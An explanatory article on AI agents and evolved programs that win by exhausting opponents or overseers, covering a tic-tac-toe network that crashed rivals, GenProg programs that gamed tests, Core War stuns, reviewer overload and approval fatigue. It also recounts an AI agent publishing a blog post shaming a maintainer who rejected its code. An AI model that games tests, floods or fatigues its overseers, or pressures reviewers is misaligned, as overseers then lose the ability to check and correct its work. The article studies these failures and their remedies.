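# AI agents that win by exhausting the resources of opponents or overseers

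## What it means to win by exhausting an evaluator

Some AI agents succeed because the party that ought to beat or judge them first runs out of memory, computing time, attention or patience. The same thing can happen in an office that pays every expense claim its only clerk has not queried by Friday. Instead of forging a false hotel bill carefully, an employee could hand it in on Thursday afternoon among 900 pages of genuine receipts. The quality of the forgery would then hardly matter, because the clerk would not reach the bill before the deadline.

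### Evaluators, budgets and defaults

An *evaluator* is the person or system that decides whether an agent has succeeded. It may be an opponent in a match, a test program, a judge model (an AI model that grades another's work) or a human reviewer. Every evaluator has a *budget*, which is the memory, computation, time or attention it can use before it must stop. Some budgets are explicit, such as the six seconds per test case allowed by the test script in *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for catching coding agents that cheat on their tests. A human reviewer's budget is usually vaguer, and often nobody knows how large it is until it runs out.

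The *default outcome* is what happens when the budget runs out before the check is finished, such as forfeit, acceptance or rejection. In the clerk's office, it is payment. Security engineers call a permissive default "failing open". MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses, gives the example of a network switch, which normally uses a table of addresses to send each message only to the machine that should receive it. If an attacker overfills the table, some switches start sending traffic to everyone, including eavesdroppers. MITRE attributes such designs to a wish to "fail functional", meaning to keep things running and spare the administrators work. The clerk's office presumably had the same motive.

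A bad default can do harm even when no budget has run out. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of simulated evolution going wrong, including several about GenProg, which repairs faulty software by evolving it. In one experiment, the test scored programs on how closely their output matched target answers in text files. One evolved program deleted the files, so the test had nothing to compare and gave a perfect score to every program in that generation. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) discusses a similar failure in current coding systems, in which code ends the test process before any answers are compared.

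The *cost ratio* is the amount of resources needed to check a submission divided by the amount needed to produce it. MITRE's *CWE-405* describes the security version, "asymmetric" consumption, in which an adversary makes a system use a lot of resources without having to do equivalent work. One of its examples is a short XML data file that defines one name for a single letter, a second name for two copies of the first, a third for two copies of the second, and so on. After 32 doublings, the last name stands for 2<sup>32</sup> letters, about 4 gigabytes, and a program that tries to write them all out may well run out of memory.

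For text and code, the ratio of review effort to production effort is rising because production keeps getting easier. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, a survey of 239 software practitioners, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) observe that AI tools can reduce the effort of writing a change without reducing the effort of reviewing it. *AI-Augmented Science and the New Institutional Scarcities* (2026) makes a similar point about research, where the effort needed to produce plausible but unreproducible work is falling faster than the effort needed to verify it. A high ratio does not mean the work is bad. Rahman and colleagues distinguish correctness from reviewability, since a correct change can be hard to review if it comes without reasons or test evidence, while an incomplete one may be easy to review if it clearly explains its purpose and risks.

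Exhaustion partly overlaps with *specification gaming*, which means scoring well on a measure without doing the task it was meant to measure. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe a simulated robot that had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's underside, so it turned the red block over instead of stacking it. Exhaustion is specification gaming when the measure counts the default outcome as a success, as when the rules of a match score a crashed opponent as a win.

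*Denial of service* means making a system unusable for others by consuming the resources it runs on. The US standards agency NIST defines it more broadly in its glossary entry *denial of service (DoS)*, which covers any prevention of authorized access and also the delay of time-critical operations, where the critical time may be milliseconds or hours. Under that definition, a queue that delays every request too long is a denial of service, even if it rejects none.

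### When exhaustion pays

An agent gains from running its evaluator out of budget only if an unfinished check leaves it better off than a finished one. Write *F* for what the agent can expect from a finished check, *D* for what it gets from the default outcome, and *c* for what it costs to exhaust the evaluator. Exhaustion pays when

*D* − *F* > *c*.

Letting agents win when an opponent crashes, or pass when a reviewer doesn't read their work, rewards the weakest agents most. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, a player that would win nine games in ten on merit gains at most 0.1 per game by crashing its opponent, while a player that would win one in ten gains up to 0.9. Similarly, when unread submissions pass, the only ones that benefit are those that would have been rejected if someone had read them.

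If the default is rejection, *D* is zero for the agent's own work, and the agent gains nothing by exhausting the check on it. The agent may still benefit when other people's work goes unread, for example because they are rivals or because its owner wants the system to stop functioning. That benefit also counts toward *D*, and it can make exhaustion worthwhile even though none of the agent's own work gets through.

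### Bad work accepted, honest work unread

Exhausting an evaluator can get bad work accepted, or it can just keep honest work from being reviewed. People often confuse these two results, and some numbers help distinguish them.

Suppose a reviewer has 10 hours a week and needs 1 hour to review a submission, which is 12 times as long as the 5 minutes a sender needs to make one. The sender can make 40 bad submissions in 3 hours 20 minutes, but reviewing them all would take 40 hours. The reviewer gets through 10 that week and rejects them all. The other 30 pass if the project accepts whatever is still unreviewed at the end of the week, but not if it rejects unreviewed submissions.

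A sender can shut out most of the honest work even if none of its own submissions are accepted. If 10 honest submissions join the 40 bad ones and the reviewer, who cannot tell them apart beforehand, picks 10 at random, each has a one in five chance of being read. On average, the reviewer reads 2 honest submissions and returns the other 8 unread.

With *B* bad submissions in the queue, the reviewer reads on average 100 / (10 + *B*) of the 10 honest ones:

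| Bad submissions | Sender's time | Honest items read, out of 10 | Bad items that pass if unread work is accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 50 min | 5 | 5 |
| 40 | 3 h 20 min | 2 | 32 |
| 90 | 7 h 30 min | 1 | 81 |

The first few bad submissions do the most damage to honest senders. A sender who spends fifty minutes on bad submissions can halve the number of readings that honest senders receive.

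The default for unreviewed items also determines who is harmed. If the project accepts them, honest senders lose nothing, since all ten of their items pass, read or unread, and the harm falls on whoever relies on the accepted work. If the project rejects them, those users are safe and the honest senders bear the loss. Changing the default therefore shifts the harm from one group to the other without adding to the reviewer's 10 hours.

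*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on human review of AI output, expresses the reviewer's limit as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of submissions, *L* is the time each one needs, and *C* is the time available. In the mixed queue, *V* × *L* is 50 hours and *C* is 10, so the reviewer can cover a fifth of the load. The reviewer may instead read everything badly, at 12 minutes apiece, and acceptance can then become the default in practice even though no rule requires it. Naito cites evidence of rushed review at patent offices. After promotions that cut the hours allotted to each application, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were on average less likely to be valid.

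### Selected, designed or unsought

Training or evolution can select for agents that exhaust others' resources. Simulated evolution copies programs, alters the copies at random and gives more offspring to those that score well. It does not check why they scored well. Lehman and colleagues recount that a tic-tac-toe player evolved this way in 1997 won by making moves so far away on the board that its opponents ran out of memory and forfeited. Limiting one resource does not always help. When researchers capped the processor time that GenProg's programs could use, evolution produced programs that slept forever. A sleeping program uses no processor time, so the cap never stopped it, and anyone waiting for a result could be left waiting indefinitely.

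People also design exhaustion attacks on purpose, without any selection. Whoever writes the XML file with its 32 doublings has worked out beforehand what it will do to the machine that opens it. The attacker can also study the evaluator's budget and default outcome before sending anything.

In other cases, the exhaustion is an unintended by-product. The ATIS telecommunications glossary entry *denial of service (DoS)* allows for accidental as well as malicious causes. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times the figure for the month before. Naito reports that the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. The applicants wanted patents and seem to have had nothing to gain from the total number of applications.

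A sender can exhaust the reviewer in the queue example without gaining from the exhaustion. Suppose the 40 low-effort submissions are merely poor, so that one in ten would pass a proper reading, and the project rejects unread work. Their sender gets on average 8 of the week's 10 readings and can expect 0.8 acceptances for 3 hours 20 minutes of work, which may be worthwhile. This sender would prefer that the reviewer had more hours, but the honest senders are still left with an average of 2 readings.

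Agents working inside organisations tend to tire their overseers as a by-product. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report for the Australian government, uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents act faster, and in greater numbers, than their overseers can follow. Repeated requests for approval wear down people's scrutiny until they approve by reflex. This decline in attention is *approval fatigue*, and it can set in long before anything visibly goes wrong.

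Exhausting an evaluator can start as a by-product of an agent's behaviour and then be reinforced by training. Reid and colleagues warn that training a model against a grader's signal creates pressure towards behaviour that exploits the grader's shortcomings, and lack of time is an obvious one. If long answers tire the graders, and tired graders approve more, training may reinforce length without anyone having planned it. The remedy also depends on how the behaviour arose. Asking for fewer submissions may work with a well-meaning contributor but will not work with an attacker, and behaviour that training has selected will probably persist until somebody changes what the training rewards.

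### Deception and threats

The survey *AI Deception* (2025) defines deception by its effects: an AI system sends signals that lead a receiver to form false beliefs and act on them in ways that benefit the system. Exhaustion, by contrast, can work on an evaluator who has no false beliefs. The clerk with the 900 pages may strongly suspect the hotel bill and still not get to it.

One way to tell exhausting an evaluator from deceiving one is to imagine that the evaluator has an unlimited budget. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that the person judging it thought it had succeeded. Another hour of footage from the same camera would not have helped that person, whereas a reviewer who had only run out of time could finish the job with another 40 hours. In practice the two often mix,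 since polished text that hides a lack of substance both misleads a reader and takes longer to see through.

Threats and pressure target an evaluator's willingness to say no. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the plotting library matplotlib, closed a pull request from an AI agent. (A *pull request* is a proposed change to a software project, and *maintainers* are the people who review such changes and can accept or refuse them.) The agent responded with a link to a blog post that accused Shambaugh of prejudice (Willison, 2026). *Malicious AI* (Schneier, 2026) reprints Shambaugh's summary, in which he describes the post as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. The agent's owner is unknown, and a commenter on Schneier's post objected that nobody can say the agent acted unsupervised without knowing its instructions. Either way, the post was an attempt to punish Shambaugh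 for a decision he had already made, so more reviewing time would not have protected him.

### Four questions for every case

Cases of exhaustion range from game programs to volunteers answering mail in the evening, and the same four questions apply to all of them.

- Which resource ran out? Memory is cheap to add, and a volunteer's patience is not.
- What happened by default when it did? The answer settles whether bad work got in or honest work was shut out.
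- Was the behaviour learned, or was it a by-product? Where people designed it as an attack, the question becomes what they knew about the evaluator.
- What fixed it, if anything did? Caps, fees and audits all turn up among the answers, and so do repairs as small as one changed line in a test program.

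## The tic-tac-toe player that crashed its opponents

In 1997 Risto Miikkulainen taught a graduate course in artificial intelligence at the University of Texas at Austin. For the final project, students wrote programs that competed in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on a board with no edges. According to Lehman and colleagues, most of the programs searched ahead through possible moves. One entry used an evolved neural network and won many games by placing its first mark extremely far away. The opposing programs enlarged their stored copies of the board to include that mark, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match.

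### How selection found the move

*Neuroevolution in Games* (Risi and Togelius, 2014) defines neuroevolution as the training of artificial neural networks through evolutionary algorithms. Here, the neural network takes the state of the board as input and outputs a move, and the weights of its many connections determine how it plays. Evolution starts with random weights, then combines and alters the weights of the networks that score well.

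The tournament entry used a method called SANE, which David Moriarty had developed as a doctoral student in Miikkulainen's group. *Evolving Neural Networks to Play Go*, by Richards, Moriarty and Miikkulainen, describes the method. SANE evolves single neurons, together with "blueprints" that list which neurons to combine into a network. Each blueprint receives the score its network earns in play, and each neuron receives the average score of the networks that contained it. In the Go experiments, roughly the top quarter of the neurons could breed, and their offspring replaced the worst neurons.

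This method does not evaluate individual moves. Richards and colleagues chose it for Go because only the final result of a game is known, and it is hard to tell which moves deserve credit. Because only results counted, a network could benefit from crashing its opponents without any information about their memory. Some networks happened to make a distant first move, their opponents crashed, and the neurons responsible left more offspring.

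Selection could favour the move only if the networks met vulnerable opponents during evolution. *Neuroevolution of Behavior*, a chapter of a 2025 textbook by Risi, Tang, Ha and Miikkulainen, suggests that they did, since it describes the network as playing against other programs submitted to the tournament.

Not all of those opponents had to be vulnerable. Let *p* be the share of opponents that crash, *w* the network's chance of winning by ordinary play, and *r* its chance of beating an opponent that survives the distant move, having wasted its own first turn. The distant move pays when

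*p* + (1 − *p*)*r* > *w*.

For a competent network with *w* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.2, more than 37.5% of opponents would have to crash. A network with random weights wins almost nothing by ordinary play, so *w* and *r* are both close to zero and even a few vulnerable opponents are enough. The move was therefore most valuable at the start of evolution, before any network could play well.

The way the tic-tac-toe network expressed its moves also helped. It output coordinates, because a board without edges has too many cells to give each one its own output. Richards and colleagues had done that in their Go networks (81 outputs for a nine-by-nine board), which therefore could not choose a point outside the board. The tic-tac-toe network's output units used an exponential activation function, so each unit summed its weighted inputs to get a number *x* and output e<sup>*x*</sup>. If *x* doubles from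 7 to 14, the coordinate rises from about 1,100 to about 1.2 million. With an ordinary linear output, *x* itself would have to reach 1.2 million, which small random changes to the weights would be unlikely to achieve.

Lehman and colleagues call the ability to name such distant cells a by-product of this encoding. The student presumably wanted a wide range of coordinates and did not plan to crash opponents. Selection then favored players that named distant cells, because doing so won games.

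Similar pressure had produced good play in Othello, where the 64-square board left no distant square to play. *Discovering Complex Othello Strategies* (Moriarty and Miikkulainen, 1995) describes networks that evolved against a search program and arrived at the "mobility" strategy, which tournament players use and which people find very hard to learn.

### The memory needed for one distant mark

Lehman and colleagues give no coordinates, so the figures here are only illustrative. Suppose *x* is 14 for both coordinates. Since e<sup>14</sup> is about 1.2 million, the opponent needs a square board with about 1.2 million cells on each side, or about 1.4 trillion cells in total. A "dense" board reserves memory for every cell, marked or not, so at one byte per cell it takes about 1.4 terabytes.

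| *x* | Coordinate, e<sup>*x*</sup> | Dense board at one byte per cell |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 148 | 22 kilobytes |
| 7 | 1,097 | 1.2 megabytes |
| 9 | 8,103 | 66 megabytes |
| 11 | 59,874 | 3.6 gigabytes |
| 14 | 1,202,604 | 1.4 terabytes |

Each additional unit of *x* multiplies the memory needed by about 7.4, so adding memory helps little. An opponent with 64 megabytes fails when *x* reaches about 9. The 2026 rules of Gomocup, an annual contest between five-in-a-row programs, allow each program 1 gigabyte, about sixteen times as much. With that allowance, an opponent using the same dense board would fail when *x* reached about 10.4.

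The memory an opponent needed also depended on the board's shape. If only one coordinate were large, an opponent that expanded its board only in that direction might need 1.2 million by 20 cells, or 24 megabytes, which some computers in 1997 could have held.

### Three ways to remove the win

The opponents could have stored a list of occupied cells instead of a dense board. With four bytes for each coordinate and one byte for the player, a mark would take nine bytes wherever it is, and a game of 100 moves would take 900 bytes. A program can also check for a win without storing the empty cells. It can look up the four nearest cells on either side of the latest mark along each of the four possible lines, which makes 32 lookups.

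Storing a move on such a "sparse" board takes about as much memory as naming the cell. Naming the distant cell takes 8 bytes, while storing the dense board takes about 180 billion times as many. The list still has a limit, because a four-byte signed number cannot go above about 2.1 billion. The network would pass that limit once *x* reached 21.5, and a program that didn't check for this might crash or record the wrong cell.

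The organisers could also have had the referee refuse any coordinate above 1,000 or below −1,000. Even a dense board would then have needed only about 4 megabytes, and ordinary play would hardly have changed, since five marks in a row have to be next to each other. Gomocup's *Detail Information* limits boards to 15 by 15 or 20 by 20 squares. The contest's submission guidelines treat a move outside the board as a failure by the program that made it, and a program that fails in more than 10% of cases faces immediate disqualification.

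A third remedy would have been to count the crash as a loss for the player whose move caused it. Selection would then have worked against the distant move. Richards and colleagues did something similar in Go. Unskilled networks could drag a game out by filling in their own safe territory, so the researchers capped the number of moves and counted an overlong game as a loss for the network. They note that this makes networks less likely to develop such play.

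If every crash counted against whoever had moved last, a program in a losing position could win by crashing on purpose, so the organisers would have to establish that the opponent's move had caused the crash. The other two remedies avoid this problem.

A rule against using an opponent's resources would not have prevented this either. The University of Denver's *Final Competition Rules* (2013), for a student tournament in the board game Breakthrough, forbid programs from using memory or processor time while the opponent is running. The Texas network could have won without breaking that rule, because its opponents allocated all the memory themselves.

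### How far to trust the story

The story first appeared in print in 2018, 21 years after the tournament. Lehman and colleagues had asked for anecdotes on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 stories as a "greatest hits" collection. They made the contributors co-authors, including Miikkulainen and Moriarty, so the account probably comes from people close to the events. It is a single paragraph that omits the code, the number of wins, the number of generations the network needed and its final place in the tournament. The two papers it cites are about Othello and SANE, and neither reports on the tournament.

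*Neuroevolution of Behavior* retells the case in one sentence and calls the game Gomoku. Miikkulainen is an author of both accounts, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

In the original account, Lehman and colleagues call the distant moves "nonexistent", which is puzzling because every cell exists on an infinitely large board. If the tournament limited coordinates, the move was illegal, and a working referee should have awarded the game to the opponent. If there was no limit, the move was legal, and the opponents lost because their programmers had not prepared them for it. The textbook describes the move only as "very far away", which doesn't settle whether there was a limit.

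The mechanism is easy to believe, since anyone can repeat the arithmetic showing that a densely stored board will fail. We know much less about how many opponents the network crashed. It may have been nearly all of them or only a few carelessly written ones, and nobody has published evidence of how well it played against programs that didn't crash.

### Strategy-game players that crashed to survive

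A better documented case comes from the Technical University of Braunschweig, where students were developing a turn-based strategy game called *Rise of Atlantis*. In *Using Genetically Optimized Artificial Intelligence to improve Gameplaying Fun for Strategical Games*, Salge, Lipski and colleagues (2008) describe evolving computer players to find flaws in the rules that would spoil the game for people.

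Each generation had 128 players. The system paired them at random and deleted the loser of each match until 32 were left. It then crossed randomly chosen survivors, with occasional mutations, to fill the population again. The researchers stopped after about 24 hours of computing. Several players evolved ways to crash the game. Salge and colleagues explain that this was an advantage because players risked deletion when they lost, and a crash prevented the loss.

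An average player had a one in four chance of being among the 32 survivors. If a crashed match deleted nobody, as the explanation implies, a player that crashed every match was certain to survive. In Texas a crash had counted as a win, but here it only had to be better than an ordinary match, which always deleted one of the two players.

One of the crashes began when a player left a hero unfed until it was close to death, which made it less effective at every task, including hiring troops. The hero then hired a troop that, by the game's formula, contained zero people. When somebody in that troop "died", the count fell to −1. The game erased troops only when their count reached exactly zero, so this one stayed. It produced food and gold every turn, could not die, and crashed the game when it entered a battle.

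The crash came from a faulty count rather than an exhausted budget. The case is still useful because it shows selection rewarding crashes in an experiment whose procedure the researchers published, though they do not say how many players crashed the game or how often. Selection may also have favoured the immortal troops for their food and gold before they caused any crash.

Salge and colleagues compared three designs of player, and the simplest was the best at finding bugs. They attributed this to its speed, which let it play more games in the time available. That fits the Texas case, where a network could also find a crash by trying many moves, without any model of its opponents' software.

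The researchers ran the exercise to find bugs and were glad to find these. Erasing any troop with zero or fewer people would have prevented this particular exploit. Deleting both players after a crash would have removed the incentive to cause one by any method, but it would also have deleted innocent opponents.

### GenProg's sleeping programs

GenProg, the program-repair tool whose candidates once deleted their own answer files, also produced programs that slept forever. *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool evolves patches for C programs that fail their tests. A candidate that passes more tests is likely to have more offspring. Random edits can easily create an infinite loop, so the researchers limited each candidate's processor time.

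*Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer, 2013), a talk by one of GenProg's developers, lists the sleeping programs among the surprises that followed. A program sleeps by having the operating system suspend it, so the limit on processor time never stopped these programs.

The sleeping programs evaded a resource limit rather than exhausting a resource. They used almost no processor time, so whatever penalty the researchers had set for exceeding the limit never applied. The opponents in Texas, by contrast, ran out of memory and forfeited. The two cases therefore need different remedies. A larger memory would have protected the Texas opponents against at least the nearer moves, but changing the processor limit from ten seconds to a thousand, or to one, would have made no difference to programs that barely used the processor. The researchers had to limit something else,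 such as elapsed time.

The same gap can appear when a limit covers only one stage of the work. Weimer recalls the team had prepared for infinite loops during testing but not during compilation. Some programs, such as language interpreters, run parts of themselves while they are being built, so a bad edit could hang GenProg before the tests began.

GenProg's candidates did sometimes exhaust their evaluator's memory. Weimer describes programs that requested memory in an endless loop until Linux, which kills processes when memory runs out, killed GenProg itself. The player in Texas also used up memory, but these programs gained nothing by it, because GenProg could not score them or give them offspring once it had stopped. The behaviour was probably just an accident of mutation.

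Crashing did work in another experiment, on the programming language PHP. PHP's test software and GenProg's own had different rules for reading the code that reports how a program ended. As a result, a program that always crashed with a segmentation fault (an attempt to use memory it isn't allowed to access) was recorded as passing, and GenProg produced one. Weimer recommends checking whether each test would pass an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes.

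## Core War programs that use up an opponent's processor time

Using up an opponent's resources is an ordinary strategy in the programming game Core War. D. G. Jones and A. K. Dewdney of the University of Western Ontario published the game's first guidelines in March 1984, and Dewdney presented it in *Scientific American* that May. Two programs, called warriors, share the memory of a simulated computer, and each executes one instruction per turn. The object is to end every process of the opposing program (Metcalf, 2024, *Core War Frequently Asked Questions (rec.games.corewar FAQ)*).

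People write warriors in Redcode, a simple assembly language. The memory, or "core", is usually a ring of 8,000 cells, each holding one instruction. Nothing separates code from data, so a warrior can overwrite any cell, including its opponent's code. The basic weapon is the instruction DAT, which ends any process that executes it.

### How processes share a warrior's turns

A process is a point in the core from which a warrior is executing instructions. Each warrior starts with one and can add more with the instruction SPL, for "split". *Annotated Draft of the Proposed 1994 Core War Standard* (Strack and Durham, 1994) sets out the rules that most players still use. On a warrior's turn, the simulator takes the process at the front of that warrior's queue, executes one instruction, and normally returns the process to the back. If the instruction is SPL, the simulator also adds a second process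 at an address it specifies. If the instruction is DAT, the simulator does not return the process, and a warrior is out when its queue is empty.

A warrior executes one instruction per turn no matter how many processes it has, so each of *n* processes runs once every *n* turns. If only one of them does useful work, the warrior runs at 1/*n* of its normal speed.

An attacker can cause this slowdown by writing SPL instructions over its opponent's code. A common trap consists of SPL 0, which adds a process at its own address, followed by JMP −1, which jumps back to the SPL. A process that enters the trap becomes two, one at each instruction. On the next pass through the queue, one jumps back and the other splits, which makes three. Later passes bring the total to 5, 8, 13 and so on, following the Fibonacci sequence.

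Suppose one of a warrior's two processes falls into such a trap at the start of a round. The other still does useful work, but it runs only once per pass through the queue, and the passes get longer as the queue grows. After 10 passes, or about 240 turns, it shares the queue with 144 useless processes. After about 13,000 turns, the queue reaches the usual limit of 8,000, and the useful process has executed 19 instructions. It executes about 8 more in the remaining 67,000 turns of a standard round, for a total of about 27, compared with 40,000 without the trap.

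The opponent still gets the same 80,000 turns, but nearly all of them go to processes that only jump and split.

### Stunning the opponent, then clearing the core

A slowed warrior is still alive, so the attacker then has to kill it. Players call the slowing stage a "stun" and the killing stage a "clear". *My First Corewar Book*, a tutorial with annotated code, includes an early example, Stefan Strack's five-instruction warrior Armadillo. Its short loop copies SPL 0 to cells at intervals of 3,039 around the ring. Eventually a copy lands on the loop's own jump instruction and breaks the loop. Armadillo's processes then fall through to its last instruction, which overwrites the core with DAT, working backwards.

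The stun matters most against replicators, which copy themselves around the core faster than a simple bomber can destroy the copies. A well-placed DAT may kill a warrior with one process, but a replicator has many and keeps adding more. A stunned replicator makes new copies very slowly, which gives the attacker time to clear the whole core.

According to the tutorial, Armadillo wins every round against a simple warrior called Wait, while an older bomber called Dwarf wins only 25% and ties the rest. These results are better evidence that Armadillo's clear works than that its stun does. Dwarf puts a DAT in every fourth cell, so it probably wins only when Wait occupies one of those cells, while Armadillo's clear reaches every cell. If Wait only waits, as its name suggests, slowing it down would have made no difference.

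Armadillo's bombs are also fairly weak. SPL 0 on its own sends each new process to the next cell, which may still hold working code. If those processes neither die nor return, the queue grows by only one process on each pass through it and holds about 140 after 10,000 turns. With JMP −1 in the cell after SPL 0, the queue would hold about 6,000 by then.

Winter Werewolf, by W. Mintardjo, drops the two-instruction trap and then clears the core twice, first with SPL 0 and then with DAT. The tutorial rates its effectiveness as "excellent" and Armadillo's as "average". Winter Werewolf takes four turns to place each trap and puts one in every eighth cell, so 1,000 traps take about 4,000 turns. The typical clear in *Miscellaneous tips & tricks*, a page of advice for players, alternates a copy with a jump, so it overwrites one cell every two turns. At that speed, each pass over 8,000 cells takes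 16,000 turns, and the whole attack would take about 36,000, less than half of a standard round.

### What the process limit and the draw rule do

When a queue is full, SPL returns the original process to the queue but adds no second one, so the trap stops growing and the useful process keeps a small guaranteed share of the turns. Even if the queue were full from the start, a single useful process would get at least as many turns as the length of the round divided by the process limit.

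| Rules | Process limit | Turns per round | Fewest useful turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Process tournament | 8 | 80,000 | 10,000 |
| 1986 standard | 64 | 100,000 | 1,562 |
| Standard tournament | 8,000 | 80,000 | 10 |
| Large-core tournament | 10,000 | 500,000 | 50 |

The figures for the 1986 standard come from Strack and Durham, and those for the tournaments from Metcalf. Under the standard tournament settings, a stun can paralyse an opponent almost completely. With a limit of 8 processes, the opponent still runs at an eighth of its normal speed, which may be enough for it to win.

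The process limit also determines how long a stunned warrior takes to die. Each turn can remove at most one process, so a warrior with 8,000 of them lasts at least 8,000 turns after the attacker has filled the core with DAT. Winter Werewolf's attack therefore takes about 44,000 turns in all. Without a limit, a trap that had run for 40,000 turns would hold about 25,000 processes, so the stun would make the victim harmless but leave the clear needing another 25,000 turns to kill it.

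Time matters because a round has a fixed number of cycles, each giving every warrior one turn. *Match Settings*, from the documentation of the online simulator corewar.io, states that a round ends in a draw when its cycles run out. By default, the simulator pMARS gives each survivor (*W*<sup>2</sup> − 1)/*S* points, where *W* warriors started and *S* survived. In a two-warrior match, a win is worth 3 points and a draw 1.

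A warrior that stuns its opponent but never kills it therefore gets 1 point for a draw, compared with 3 for a win. If it would otherwise win a share *p* of its rounds and lose the rest, it would average 3*p* points, so forcing a draw every time would help only if *p* were below one third. A strong warrior gains from stunning its opponent only if it then kills it. In the Texas tic-tac-toe tournament, a crashed opponent forfeited, so exhaustion alone earned a full win and could help even a strong player.

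### Warriors that evolution and language models wrote

Researchers have evolved warriors since at least the early 1990s. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) describes most of this earlier work as effective only on small cores. It credits Corno, Sánchez and Squillero, who used a system called μGP, with some of the best "nano" warriors. The nano tournament uses an 80-cell core and limits warriors to five instructions, so the search space is much smaller than in the standard game.

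Kumar and colleagues at MIT and Sakana AI used a language model to write and alter warriors for the standard core. In each round, the model produces candidates, the candidates fight in the simulator, and the best one becomes that round's champion. The next round's warrior has to do well against all the earlier champions at once. The method is named after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

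A warrior scores more the longer it survives and the fewer other warriors are alive with it. In a battle of *N* warriors, *N* points are spread evenly over the time steps, and the warriors alive at each step share that step's points. If two warriors both last to the end, each gets 1. If one dies halfway through, it gets 0.5 and the survivor gets 1.5. Stunning an opponent without ever killing it earns no extra points, though it may keep the attacker alive.

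To keep its candidates varied, the search also sorted them into categories based on how many processes they had created and how much of the core they had touched. Each new candidate competed only with the current best in its category. Performance fell when the researchers removed this sorting.

The first experiment used a single round. For each of 294 human-written warriors, GPT-4.1 mini evolved a program over 1,000 iterations to beat it. Warriors that the model wrote without evolution beat only 1.7% of the human warriors on average. After evolution, 89.1% of the human warriors lost to at least one evolved warrior, and 96.3% lost to or tied with at least one. But individual evolved warriors were brittle, beating or tying only 27.9% of the human warriors on average.

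Using several rounds made the warriors more general. The researchers started 96 separate runs from different human warriors and tested the champions against 317 human designs. On average, champions beat or tied a larger share of these designs with each round. One of the best warriors beat 80.13% and beat or tied 84.54%. Champions from different runs also came to perform slightly more alike against the same opponents, although their code remained as varied as before.

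Warriors that created many processes tended to do best, especially if they touched little of the core. Kumar and colleagues explain that an opponent has to stop every one of those processes. Multiplying a warrior's own working processes in this way is the defensive use of SPL. Armadillo does this with its first instruction, an SPL 0 that keeps feeding new processes into its bombing loop.

Neither Kumar and colleagues nor Sakana AI's web summary, *Digital Red Queen*, reports that any evolved warrior flooded an opponent's queue. The evolved strategies listed in the summary are targeted bombing, self-replication and "massive multithreading" (using many processes). Some warriors may still have used flooding, since human players have done so for decades and a warrior's count of created processes would not show it. Any processes the warrior forced on its opponent would appear in the opponent's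 count instead.

It would be fairly easy to test whether evolution had found the stun. The researchers' display already colours each cell by the warrior that last changed it. Someone could rerun the battles and count how often a warrior executed an SPL that its opponent had written. If warriors often did this and then died, that would be good evidence that evolution had found the stun.

### Why the stun is legitimate play

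Stunning an opponent in Core War is not specification gaming, because the task is to stop the other program and slowing it down first is one of the skills the game tests. The Texas tournament, by contrast, was meant to reward skill at getting five marks in a row, which a program didn't need in order to crash its opponent.

The people who run Core War have long known about the stun and have kept it. *Listing by types of components*, an index to an archive of warriors, includes "stun" as an ordinary category, alongside replicators and bombers. Stefan Strack, who wrote Armadillo, was one of the two editors of the 1994 draft, which specifies what SPL does when the queue is full and lets organisers choose the limit. Players who dislike mass splitting can enter the tournament with a limit of eight processes.

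Players also know about the attack before they write their warriors, so it is fair to expect them to defend against it. One defence is to have many useful processes running before the attack. If *u* of a warrior's *n* processes do useful work, it keeps *u*/*n* of its speed. A warrior with 200 processes therefore runs at half speed if 100 of them are useful, but at a two-hundredth of its speed if only one is. *My First Corewar Book* describes a bomber called Cannonade Stone that splits so fast that stunning other parts of the warrior does not stop it. Another defence is to be hard to find. Many warriors copy their working code to a distant part of the core and leave the original as a decoy, on which an attacker may waste its bombs.

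The rules for losing have also changed. Coding Horror's *Core War*, a blog post about the game, describes a simpler version in which a program lost as soon as the simulator could not execute one of its instructions, so a single hit could decide the battle. Now a program survives until its last process dies, so extra processes help protect it, and attackers have a reason to stun it before trying to kill it.

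The same game can still produce specification gaming if a warrior exhausts the simulator instead of its opponent. Kumar and colleagues had to add safeguards to their simulator because code written by the language model exploited edge cases, such as exponential growth that produced enormous integers. The 1994 draft requires all arithmetic to be modulo the size of the core, so no number in an 8,000-cell core can exceed 7,999. The enormous integers therefore came from a fault in the simulator, not from the rules of the game. The researchers do not report whether any warrior won a battle this way, but such a win would have been much more like the one in Texas.

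## Inputs that make AI models waste computation

A Core War program slows its opponent by overwriting the opponent's code. Outside the game, an attacker can often slow a program just by sending it valid data, because an algorithm that is fast on average may be very slow on a few unusual inputs. In *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* (2003), Crosby and Wallach showed that attackers could work out such inputs for several common programs.

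### Fast on average, slow on chosen inputs

The main example is the hash table, which programs use to store items and find them quickly. A formula called a hash function turns each item into a number that determines which of many "buckets" the item goes into. To find an item, the program computes its number and searches only the matching bucket.

Suppose a program adds 1,000 items to a hash table with 1,000 buckets, and compares each new item with everything already in its bucket to avoid duplicates. If the items scatter at random, this takes about 500 comparisons in total. If they all land in one bucket, the second item needs one comparison, the third needs two and the last needs 999, for a total of 499,500. Finding an item then takes time proportional to the number stored, when it should take roughly the same time however full the table is. Ordinary items will almost never all land in one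 bucket, but someone who knows the hash function can choose items that do.

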